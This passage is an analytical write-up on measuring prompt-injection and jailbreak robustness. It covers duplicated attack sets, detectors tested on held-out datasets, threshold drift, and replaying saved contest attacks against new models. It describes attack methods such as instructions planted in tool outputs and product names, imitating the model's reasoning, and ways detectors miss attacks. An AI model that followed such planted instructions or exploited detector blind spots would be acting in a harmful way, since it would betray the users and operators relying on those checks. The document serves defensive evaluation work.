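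Another reason Dziemian and colleagues left repetition in is that they didn't see a clear right way to remove it. When they sorted the Arena's attempts into 27 strategies, they noticed that some people may have used one strategy again and again, which would bias the results. Leaving the repeats in is reasonable, because a contestant who changes a few words after each failure is adapting, and keeping only one attempt would hide how many tries the success took.

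However, it makes small differences between strategies hard to interpret. The three most successful strategies had ASRs of 4.3%, 4.1% and 4.0%. The top one had 13,878 attempts, so about 28 fewer successes would have tied it with the second. One person contributed 63 near-identical successes in the largest group of copies, so a single active contestant could plausibly change the order.

The effect on the Arena's benchmark of 2,679 attacks is smaller, because 63 attacks would be only 2.4% of it. But shared templates affected some models during the contest. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply around the time contestants discovered templates that worked widely. A practical compromise is to publish the full data with a label for each contestant and each group, so that others can recalculate the rates with the repeats removed.

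### Collections merged from many sources

Merging attack sets adds another kind of repetition, because the sets often contain entries copied from one another, as those derived from AdvBench do. To avoid this, Gallivanone and colleagues chose benchmarks that were not direct extensions of one another, but they still found overlap.

*SoK* compiles 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources into a dataset called JailbreakDB. Each prompt's source label can name a dataset, a larger collection or an attack method, and these categories overlap. For example, an AdvBench request with a string from the search method GCG could reasonably be labeled as AdvBench, GCG or a collection that includes both. The number of sources is therefore a poor guide to how many are independent.

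The total also combines different harmful requests with different ways of disguising them. JailbreakDB counts plain harmful requests as jailbreak prompts, along with requests that someone has disguised or put in a template, though a separate column marks which is which. One request with 20 disguises could therefore contribute 21 prompts, and one template used with 500 requests could contribute 500.

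A tester does best to look for copies across the whole collection before sampling from it or dividing it by source. Otherwise, a sample with equal numbers from each source label may include the same attack several times, and a detector may be trained on an attack under one label and tested on it under another. It helps to merge copies into one record that keeps all of their labels, rather than delete the extras, because the tester can then check whether an attack with five labels is popular or whether five collections copied it from the same place.

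Large collections like this are still useful because they may contain rare attacks that smaller sets lack. A tester could group the prompts by trick and take a few with different requests from each group. The tester may well learn more about a system from 500 prompts chosen this way than from 50,000 drawn at random, if most of the 50,000 use the same few tricks.

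## Checking whether a detector's score survives a change of dataset

Even after a developer removes every duplicate from an attack set, a detector trained on it can learn to recognise the set rather than the attacks. Suppose the film studio trains a filter on attacks from a password game and ordinary emails from an office archive. All the emails have a subject line and none of the attacks do, so the filter can score perfectly by flagging any text without one. That filter will miss attacks sent by email, because they have subject lines too.

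Researchers call a clue like the subject line a shortcut. Shortcuts are easiest to learn when each dataset is wholly malicious or wholly benign, because anything that identifies the dataset also shows whether the input is malicious. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 inputs and merged two of them, both password games, into one. Of the 17 that remained, six contain only attacks and five contain only ordinary text.

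The datasets were easy to tell apart. A classifier trained to name the dataset an input came from was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. Some clues are obvious. Every prompt from Mosscap, a password game from the makers of Gandalf, comes after the same instruction to protect the same password, so a detector could learn to treat that instruction as a sign of an attack.

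### Holding out one dataset at a time

Ordinary testing hides shortcuts. In five-fold cross-validation, the tester shuffles all the inputs, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. Nearly every dataset then appears in both training and testing. A leave-one-dataset-out test avoids this:

1. Set aside one whole dataset.
2. Train the detector from scratch on all the others.
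3. Test it on the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat until each dataset has had its turn.
5. Compare each result with the detector's score when part of the same dataset is in the training data.

Fomin, who works at the security firm Zenity, ran this test on linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with the dataset held out. With three other models, it fell from above 0.99 to between 0.829 and 0.920. Part of the drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, whose scales can differ. But accuracy on individual datasets fell too:

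| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

On Mosscap, the share of attacks the probe missed rose from 0.5% to about 20%. On the Enron emails, false alarms rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, which would make a mail filter annoying to use. The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so a gap as small as SafeGuard's may not reflect a real difference.

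Datasets that are wholly malicious or wholly benign can't be the only cause of the drop, because scores also fell by 25 points on Jayavibhav and 18 on Qualifire, which contain both classes. A held-out dataset may also contain a kind of attack, or use a definition of "attack", that none of the others share. In that case, the detector fails because it had no similar examples to learn from, rather than because it learned a shortcut. The test can't distinguish between these two causes, but either would also lower the detector's performance in use.

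### Detection rates by source

Fomin's datasets include curated and competition attacks but no framework probes. Munirathinam tested a detector from his own project on all three kinds of attack. It looks for fixed text patterns, and its rules were not designed or tuned using garak, InjecAgent or the academic templates. The table gives the share of attacks each detector caught. The probe detector's figures are for datasets held out from its training.

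| Attacks | Source | Munirathinam's text patterns | Fomin's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak, two families of probes | Framework | 55.2% | |
| LLMail-Inject | Competition | 97.8% | 71.4% |
| Mosscap | Competition | | 79.4% |
| AdvBench | Curated | | 90.8% |
| HarmBench | Curated | | 42.8% |
| InjecAgent | Curated | 85.2% | 98.9% |
| Academic templates | Curated | 64.0% | |
| Deepset | Curated | 1.7% (1 of 60) | |

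No source is consistently easier than the others. The probe's results on curated sets range from 42.8% to 98.9%, and its results on both competition sets fall within that range. Which set is easier also depends on the detector. The text patterns did better on LLMail-Inject than on InjecAgent, while the probe did better on InjecAgent.

How often the text patterns caught an attack depended more on the kind of attack than on who wrote it. The patterns caught about 92% of attacks that openly override the model's instructions, averaged across garak, InjecAgent and the academic templates, but only about 37% of subtler indirect injections. They caught almost none of the attacks in Deepset because most of those are paraphrased.

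The 97.8% score on LLMail-Inject is less impressive than it looks. The sample contained no ordinary emails to test for false alarms. Some contestants had also sent harmless test messages, and the patterns probably flagged some of those too.

The probe's results depend heavily on how it was built. Reading the model's activity a few tokens later raised detection on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0% but lowered it on LLMail-Inject from 71.4% to 29.1%. Replacing Llama with Qwen 3.5 2B lowered detection on InjecAgent from 98.9% to zero. A low detection rate on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that its attacks are hard to detect in general.

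Related datasets can also make a held-out result look too good. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, average detection on them fell from about 71% to 45%.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) reports much better transfer between such lists. A linear probe trained on JailbreakBench caught all 520 AdvBench requests and 398 of 400 from HarmBench. But JailbreakBench shares much of its origin with those lists, so this is a small change of dataset. The task was also easier than Fomin's, which included detecting injections and password tricks as well as harmful requests.

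### Finding shortcuts does not remove them

Fomin looked for shortcuts using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that ideally each stand for one concept. A linear probe multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Positive coefficients count towards "attack" and negative ones towards "ordinary". A coefficient that depends on a single dataset will change a lot when that dataset is left out of the training data.

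Let w be a feature's coefficient after training on everything, and w₋ᵢ its coefficient after training without dataset i. The feature's coefficient retention is

r = minᵢ (w₋ᵢ / w),

the lowest ratio across all the datasets left out. For example, a feature for role-play might have a coefficient of 2.0 that never falls below 1.8, for a retention of 0.9. A feature for email headers might go from −2.0 to −0.1 when the Enron emails are missing, for a retention of 0.05. A negative retention means that the coefficient changed sign, so the feature now counts towards the opposite answer.

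With Llama, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients had a retention of 0.5 or less and were counted as shortcuts. The cutoff is a judgement call, and 0.3 would give 7 shortcuts while 0.7 would give 28. Eight of the 14 were not much more common in attacks than in ordinary text. The other six were much more common in attacks, so simply comparing how often they appear would have missed them.

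Deleting the 14 shortcut features barely changed the average AUROC on the held-out mixed datasets, which fell from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features carried much of the same information, just as an email without its header still has a greeting and a signature. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts found in this way cause the gap.

Seven standard remedies did not close the gap either, changing accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. The worst removed the 16 directions in the model's activity that best identified the datasets. Removing them raised detection by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, while removing random directions had almost no effect overall. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to help identify attacks too. For example, an instruction inside a tool's reply is typical of InjecAgent and is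 also a real sign of injection.

### Fifteen detectors on new data

Training a detector 17 times is feasible for a simple probe, but it takes a lot of compute for a large model and is usually impossible for a detector that someone else released. A tester can instead run the finished detector on several dissimilar datasets. Liu (2026) did this in *Passing the Test You Trained On* with 15 public detectors, none of them Liu's own.

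The test needed outputs from an agent's tools that were reliably labelled as clean or injected. AgentDojo lists the correct tool calls for each user task, so Liu ran those calls without a language model and saved the results, which contained no attacks. Liu then planted an attack everywhere an attacker could write, repeated the calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Searching for the attack text would have missed some cases because AgentDojo changes the line breaks in long passages.

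A second set came from τ-bench, which simulates customer-service agents. Liu planted InjecAgent's instructions in its product names, which a marketplace seller could write. The third set was BIPIA. The table shows the share of attacks that six of the detectors each caught at a threshold that flagged 1% of the ordinary inputs in the same set.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
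| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |

A company that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which ranked thirteenth of 15 on AgentDojo. Liu compared the full rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of detector pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, so about half of the 105 pairs were in the same order on both, as would happen by chance. It was 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, which could also be chance with only 15 detectors.

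The AgentDojo figures are less precise than they look, because the 585 ordinary outputs seem to be 195 outputs counted three times, once for each attack template. If so, the 1% threshold depends on the one or two outputs that the detector scores as most suspicious. PIGuard's main problem on AgentDojo is false alarms. At its default threshold, it caught about 73% of the attacks but also flagged 20% of the ordinary outputs.

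Akinrele and Gowda (2026) also found in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that the best detector changes with the test set. They trained several detectors on AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Deepset, then tested them on other datasets. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector based on the language model DeBERTa caught 74.4% of attacks from the training sources, but 33.7% of HarmBench's requests in a test whose ordinary inputs came from another new dataset. On a third test set, whose ordinary prompts contain words typical of attacks, a simple word-frequency classifier had the best overall score.

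Some of the detectors compared used the researchers' own scoring rules, so the researchers also tested LLM Guard, an outside product. At a 1% false-positive rate, LLM Guard caught none of the attacks in the third test set, but on Qualifire it did better than the detectors it was compared with.

### False alarms carry over better

Liu found that detector rankings on AgentDojo and τ-bench matched much more closely for false alarms than for detection. At the detectors' default thresholds, Kendall's tau between the two false-alarm rankings was 0.67, which means that roughly five in six pairs of detectors were in the same order on both benchmarks. Horizon-Labs flagged 0.0% of ordinary tool outputs on AgentDojo and 0.7% on τ-bench, while ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% and 66.9%.

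False alarm rates on ordinary prose did not predict these rates. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of business emails, but tool outputs are often lists, records or short confirmations, which look different from emails. PIGuard, for example, assigned a probability of almost 1 that a message confirming a password change was an attack.

False alarms add up over a task. The AgentDojo tasks had about 3.5 tool outputs each, and ProtectAI v2 raised at least one false alarm in 69.1% of the tasks. An agent that stops at every alarm would fail most of these tasks even if nobody attacked it.

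False alarms are also easy to measure, because the test needs no attacks. The studio could run each candidate detector on a few hundred outputs from its own tools and reject any that flag too many. It would still need attacks to choose among the rest, since a detector that never flags anything would pass this test.

### Auditing the training data

According to *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), developers of released detectors report near-perfect accuracy on their own evaluation sets. To judge such a score, a tester needs to know how closely those sets resemble the training data. Liu searched two detectors' published training data for text from the benchmarks.

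PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, including emails and tables with planted instructions. These contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and none from its test half. PIGuard caught 97.9% of attacks on both halves together and 95.1% on the test half alone, so having seen the exact attacks made little difference. But the test attacks still appeared in the same kinds of document as the training attacks.

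PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the nine unseen attacks. With so few unseen attacks the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that training on the text helped.

The five relevant parts of Horizon-Labs's training data contained none of the benchmarks' attacks, but they did contain instructions planted in documents and tool replies. Horizon-Labs had the highest detection rate on both agent benchmarks. Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters more than whether the training data and the benchmarks share attack strings.

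That conclusion fits both audits, but form can't be the whole explanation. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo attacks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 69.4%, although its documentation mentions no such training. Horizon-Labs is also newer than PIGuard and uses a different base model, so the two differ in more than their training inputs.

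Some developers check whether their detector's training data overlaps with the test benchmarks. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found no ten-word sequence that appeared in both, though this doesn't rule out paraphrases. *StepGuard* (2026) compared embeddings and found that at least 99.7% of test instructions had no training instruction with a similarity of 0.90 or more. The descriptions of the agents' tools overlapped more, so the researchers retrained the detector without the similar tools, and its performance did not fall systematically. Retraining gives better evidence than a similarity score because it tests whether the overlap affected performance.

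A large drop on new data does not prove that a detector memorised the old data. *GuardNet* (2026), which introduces a competing detector, reports that ProtectAI v2 had a perfect F1 score on a set that overlaps with public data and an F1 of zero on JailbreakBench. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and it is zero when a detector catches no attacks. *GuardNet* presents this drop as evidence of memorisation.

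But ProtectAI v2 is meant to detect injections, and JailbreakBench's list contains plain harmful requests. Fomin found that the detector caught none of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, but 73.6% of jailbreaks and all of the attacks from password games. The zero therefore probably reflects what the detector is designed to catch, regardless of any memorisation.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten models that screen for unsafe content and reported a 57.2% drop in performance on newly written prompts. It suggests that the models may have been trained on benchmark prompts. That is plausible, but the new prompts may also have been harder. Auditing the training data, or testing on new prompts as difficult as the old ones, would help separate the two explanations.

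### Thresholds move with the data

Choosing a new threshold for each test set, as Liu did, is useful for comparing detectors, but operators have to set the threshold before they know what inputs will arrive. In Fomin's test, the best threshold for a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured how changing the dataset affected three detectors made by others. For each detector, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of Deepset's ordinary prompts, then kept it for all the other datasets. "Hijacks" in the table are instructions hidden in BIPIA documents that change the form of the model's output, for example by making it reply in code or another language. NotInject is a set of ordinary prompts that contain words common in attacks.

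| Detector | BIPIA documents flagged without an attack | NotInject prompts flagged | Jailbreaks missed | Hijacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 39.7% | 46.0% | 13.6% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 14.5% | 19.2% | 1.0% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 2.7% | 13.0% | 8.3% | 96.7% |

The 1% false-alarm rate did not hold on any of these sets, and on BIPIA documents ProtectAI v2's rate was 40 times as high. The detector already misses 69.3% of hijacks, and raising its threshold to reduce false alarms would make it miss more.

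Biswas emphasises that the detectors were almost certain that the attacks they missed were harmless, with an average probability of at least 99%. This follows largely from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. A detector misses an attack only if the attack scores below the threshold, so every missed attack must have been given at least a 97% chance of being harmless.

The results on calibration are more informative, because they don't depend on the threshold. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the inputs to which it gives a 10% chance of being an attack really are attacks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model had a calibration error of 0.062 on a mix of 60 harmful injections and 778 ordinary documents, but 0.907 on the 60 attacks alone. A detector that gave every input a score of zero would have had an overall error of 60/838, or 0.072, which is only slightly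 worse than 0.062. Evaluations should therefore report calibration error for attacks separately.

A detector with a badly set threshold can still be good at separating attacks from ordinary inputs. Biswas also asked a general-purpose language model to judge the inputs. It missed 80.5% of hijacks at the threshold set on Deepset, but its AUROC on them was 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1% of the ordinary documents. A lower threshold would have caught more hijacks with a modest increase in false alarms. The operator could find that threshold by collecting ordinary documents like the ones the detector will screen.

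Some thresholds carry over reasonably well to new datasets. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) trained its own detector on Enron emails and set the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. With the same threshold on other collections of documents, the detector had false-positive rates between 3.6% and 8.5% and caught every attack. These results are for 100-word excerpts, and the full documents needed a different threshold.

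In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tested their company's detector, Gate, on 16 datasets using a single threshold. It caught 95.4% of attacks with 1.0% false alarms. Using one threshold is more realistic than setting a separate one for each benchmark, but these figures come from ordinary cross-validation, so Gate had trained on other inputs from the same datasets. The best threshold ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 across the five cross-validation rounds, which Goehausen and Sousa describe as "tight clustering".

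One check for leaked test data compares the existing predictions of the detector, Gate, with shuffled labels. Even a detector that had memorised every answer would score no better than chance on this check, so it cannot detect leakage. The leave-one-dataset-out test is more useful, and showed that Gate did far worse than average on one benchmark built around role-play.

### Choosing datasets that differ enough

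A leave-one-dataset-out test is more demanding when its datasets differ more. If the studio holds out one password game but trains on three others, a good result mostly shows that its filter recognises password games. Holding out all four at once would better test how the filter handles an unfamiliar kind of attack. Fomin recommends using datasets with different kinds of attack and formatting, and suggests checking that they differ by training a classifier to tell them apart.

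Mixing sources within each class also makes shortcuts less useful. The studio could collect ordinary player questions alongside its password-game attacks, and add emails with planted instructions alongside its ordinary emails. Rewriting the text can help remove formatting clues, but it can also add new ones. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, uses GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase all the ordinary prompts it takes from other collections. If the attacks in such a set have not been paraphrased in the same way, a detector may learn to treat GPT-4o-mini's style as a sign that an input is safe.

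It is also best to collect the test data after finishing the detector, or to have someone else write it. Munirathinam built a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style and reports a perfect score on 80 documents made with knowledge of how it works. The detector caught none of the 30 attacks in a new set of 50 documents, where the planted instructions matched the tone of the surrounding text.

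Even a good result on very different datasets doesn't show how well a detector would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. Fomin and Liu both leave adaptive attacks out of their tests, and Liu therefore treats the detection rates as upper bounds.

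## Replaying old attacks against a new model

Adaptive attackers are expensive, so testers often save the attacks that worked on earlier models and send them to the new one. The film studio could save every message that made last year's chatbot reveal an ending and send them all to this year's. Reusing the messages requires no contestants, and every version of the chatbot is tested on the same ones.

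An attack's source model is the model on which someone first found it, and the target model is the one tested in the replay. Nobody has yet searched for attacks on the new model itself, so a replay can only reveal weaknesses that the new model shares with older ones.

### Why some winning attacks fail the second time

A replay set contains only attacks that succeeded at least once, and some of them succeeded by chance. Suppose contestants send the studio's chatbot 1,000 weak attacks that each work 5% of the time and 20 strong ones that each work 90% of the time. About 50 weak attacks and 18 strong ones will succeed, so the studio saves 68. If it sends these to the same chatbot again, it should expect 2.5 successes from the weak attacks and 16.2 from the strong ones, for a total of only 27.5% of the set.

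In general, let p be an attack's chance of success, and let E stand for the average over all the attacks that contestants sent. If attempts are independent, the expected share of winners that succeed again is

E[p²] / E[p].

If every attack has the same probability p of working, this equals p, because the attacks that succeeded are no better than the ones that failed. If every attack either always works or never works, it equals 1.

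Many of the attacks that succeeded in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena also failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same models. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. That share is high for Claude Opus 4.5, since only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded during the contest. If every attempt had been equally likely to work, only about 0.5% of the successful ones would have worked again. Much of the contestants' success against Opus must therefore have come from a few fairly reliable attacks.

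To remove attacks that succeeded by chance, a tester can run each successful attack several more times on its source model and keep those that usually work. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack once per model because there were so many attacks, and they warn that single runs may be unreliable.

### The Arena replay

Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them on 15 models: the 13 from the contest, Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of Kimi K2 with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Four of the 15 can't read images, so they received only the 2,449 attacks that don't involve a graphical interface.

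| Target model | Success rate in the contest | Success rate in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not in the contest | 16% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 4.8% | 30% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | Not in the contest | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Under 8.5% | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL | Under 8.5% | 53% |

The replay rates are much higher because the contest rates include all the failed attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 17 times Opus 4.5's in the contest and 18 times in the replay. But Gemini was by far the weakest model in the contest, and in the replay it did better than both Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier.

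The mix of tasks is probably part of the reason. In the contest, attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time when it was operating a graphical interface and 8.9% when it was using other tools. Only 230 of the 2,679 replayed attacks involve a graphical interface. The mix can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini would still have had the highest rate in the contest without the graphical interface tasks.

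The limit on saved attacks may also matter. A contestant who found a trick that worked on Gemini could use it repeatedly with small changes, and each success raised Gemini's contest rate. The replay set has at most nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario, so it excludes most of these repeats.

The contest measured how often people succeeded when they could experiment on the model, whereas the replay mostly measured how well attacks found on other models carried over. The contest ranking is therefore more relevant if attackers can experiment on the studio's chatbot, and the replay ranking is more relevant if the studio mainly expects people to copy attacks that worked elsewhere.

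### Attacks from robust models carry over better

The success of a replayed attack depended heavily on its source model.

| Source model | Attacks | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | At least 12% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

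Attacks that worked on Opus, the most robust model, also worked on every other model about half the time or more. None of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found the same asymmetry in Gray Swan's earlier contest, and also found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental flaws in how models follow instructions. That may be right, but a simpler explanation also fits. If attacks differ mainly in strength, a robust model stops all but the strongest, and those will work on weaker models too. Contestants could also take a trick that had already worked on several models and try it on Opus, which would make the attacks on Opus look more transferable than if people had developed them on Opus alone.

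The figures for Opus are also rough. With 44 attacks, a success rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, or more if some of the attacks are near-copies of each other.

Imitating the model's own reasoning was the most successful strategy in the contest, but in the replay it worked 27% of the time, behind three other strategies at around 30%. Dziemian and colleagues think this may be because models expect their reasoning in different formats.

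### How the mix of sources changes the score

Attacks from different sources succeed at different rates against a new model, so the choice of sources for a replay set partly determines the result. Suppose attacks from a weak source model never work on a very robust target, and attacks from a strong source model work 12% of the time. A set of 100 attacks would then produce between 0 and 12 successes on average, depending on how many came from the strong model.

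| Attacks from the weak source | Attacks from the strong source | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 50 | 6.0% |
| 10 | 90 | 10.8% |

The Arena set is closest to the first row. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two Nova models, Qwen3 VL and DeepSeek V3.1 supplied 1,460 of its attacks, or 54%. The three Claude models together supplied 337.

The attacks in the set from Gray Swan's earlier contest are spread much more evenly across models. The set has up to five attacks for each combination of 22 models and 44 scenarios. It contains 4,700 of a possible 4,840, so nearly every model must account for close to its full share. A low score on this set is better evidence of robustness than the same score on a set made mostly of attacks on weak models, if the two sets are otherwise similar.

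One remedy is to calculate the success rate for each source model and then average those rates. In the example, this gives 6% for every mix. But Opus's 44 attacks would then count as much as Gemini's 344, so a few lucky results could noticeably change the score. Publishing the rate for each source avoids having to choose a weighting.

Another problem is that the set includes attacks found on the target itself. Opus 4.5 failed on about 67 of the 2,679 attacks, and at least 22 of those were among the 44 that contestants had found on Opus. Its failure rate on the other 2,635 attacks was at most about 1.7%, compared with 2.5% on the full set. None of the attacks in the set were found on a new model, so comparing it with an older model that does have such attacks in the set overstates the new model's relative robustness.

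This bias is sometimes too small to matter. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 16%, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had supplied 344 attacks. Even if all 344 had worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, its rate on the rest would have been about 37%. Gemini 3 Pro clearly resisted these attacks better, whether because it is more robust in general or because it was trained on similar attacks.

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the safety report released with the model), Anthropic marked the results for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as not comparable because contestants had targeted both models in the round that supplied the attacks. By September, it had stopped reporting results for such models. Removing only the attacks found on each model would be less drastic, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem, since contestants may have tried the remaining attacks on that model too.

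### How attack sets age

A replay set becomes less useful as models improve, because eventually almost none of its attacks work. In 2025, most models violated their rules in nearly every scenario of Gray Swan's first set within 10 to 100 attempts. Later that year, according to The Decoder, attack success rates against GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were still as high as 92% on Gray Swan's benchmark. By June 2026, Claude models had nearly saturated the first set, and Anthropic stopped using it as its main comparison with other developers' models.

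Its replacement had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on several models, which removes many of the weak ones but also removes any that exploit a flaw in just one model. By September, Anthropic was reporting results on an enlarged version with nine more scenarios and 1,804 attacks in all. Two models have scores on both versions, with The Decoder giving the earlier ones:

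| Model | Success within 15 attempts, earlier set | Success within 15 attempts, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |

Both rates more than doubled, although the models have the same names and ranked in the same order. The test setup also changed, because some requests now went to an older Claude model when a safety filter flagged them. That probably wasn't the main cause of the increase, because on the enlarged set, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in 1.13% of the runs that went to an older model and 1.43% of the runs that Fable 5 handled itself.

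The new scenarios are a more likely cause. If the score is a simple average over scenarios, and the rates in the old 28 didn't change, the nine new ones must have averaged about 14% for Opus 5 and 18% for Fable 5. Their rates may have been higher because the attacks were newer or because the tasks were harder to defend. A developer that had kept using the old set would have reported less than half the rate measured on the expanded set.

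Even the enlarged set may soon be too easy for some models. Claude Fable 5.1 failed in 5 of 7,124 runs, so one or two more failures would have changed its score noticeably. But the set is still informative about other developers' models. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among those in Anthropic's comparison, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%.

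### Keeping the set current

Dziemian and colleagues planned to update the Arena every quarter with new scenarios and models, but the contests have been more frequent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the AI company Reflection's first open-weight model, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026.

New rounds keep the attacks current but make progress harder to track. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% in July with Fable 5's 6.5% in September would exaggerate the gap between the models, because the scores come from different attack sets. To avoid this, a tester can run a few older models on each new set, as Anthropic did with Opus 5 and Fable 5.

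However, each contest needs current models as targets, and a model that contestants have attacked is no longer a fair point of comparison. An organiser could keep one or two models out of every contest to use for comparison. The studio could likewise store an old version of its chatbot that nobody is allowed to attack between tests.

### What developers may have seen

A set can also lose its value because developers train on it, as may have happened with the public prompts from JailbreakBench.

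Like MLCommons, Gray Swan keeps most of its attack texts private, partly to prevent this. Anyone can download the Arena's test environment and try their own attacks in it, but to run the full benchmark they have to ask Gray Swan.

Developers may still have seen attacks from a private dataset, however. Dziemian and colleagues share attack data with the developers that took part, giving each one the attacks on its own models and on all the open-weight models. Of the benchmark's 2,679 attacks, 957 were found on the four open-weight models and 337 on Claude models, so Anthropic could have received 48% of the benchmark. OpenAI could have received 46%. Government institutes in the UK and the US receive all the attacks.

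The stated purpose of sharing the attacks is to support robustness research, which could well include training. Training on them would be sensible, since a developer should try to fix known weaknesses in its model, but it would make the score harder to interpret. Anthropic says that its models never see the environments in its own browser test during training, but it doesn't say this about the Gray Swan attacks. That isn't evidence that it trained on them. Later rounds may also have different sharing terms.

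Gray Swan could do a partial check without knowing what a developer did, by comparing the new model's results on the attacks Gray Swan shared with that developer and the attacks it didn't share. If the model resists the shared attacks much better, and the source models in both groups were about equally robust, it has probably learned from the shared attacks in particular. If it resists both groups equally well, any training has at least generalised to other attacks from the same contest.

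### Saved attacks in recent model reports

Reflection's report on Beam includes several kinds of replay, one of which is the Arena. Reflection plots the Arena results, and the accompanying text describes the contest and its scenarios, but not how many attacks Beam faced or which models they came from. Without knowing the mix of sources, a reader can't tell whether a low attack success rate means that Beam resisted strong attacks or mostly faced weak ones.

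In another test, Gray Swan replayed 85 recordings of agents at work, stopping each at the point where an attacker could insert text. An automated attacker then wrote new injections for Beam, so the test reused the situations but not the attacks. Reflection warns that a model may behave unexpectedly when it continues another model's work. It also notes that the attacker had trained against Claude models. Such an attacker may miss flaws specific to Beam, although the Arena results suggest that attacks that beat Claude models often work on other models.

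Reflection also tested 11 models, including Beam, with AgentDojo's default attack, a fixed message made to look like it comes from the user. The attack succeeded less than 1% of the time against five of the models and 3.1% of the time against Beam, but 32.5% against GPT-OSS-120B and 43.4% against Inkling 1T. So a well-known attack can still expose weak models, but it can't show which of the strong ones are more robust.

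When Reflection added a short instruction to ignore commands in tool outputs, the rate for Inkling 1T fell from 43.4% to 1.1%. This is a simple and useful defence against that message. Reflection says the test doesn't measure robustness to attackers who adapt, and someone who knew about the instruction could write a message to get around it.

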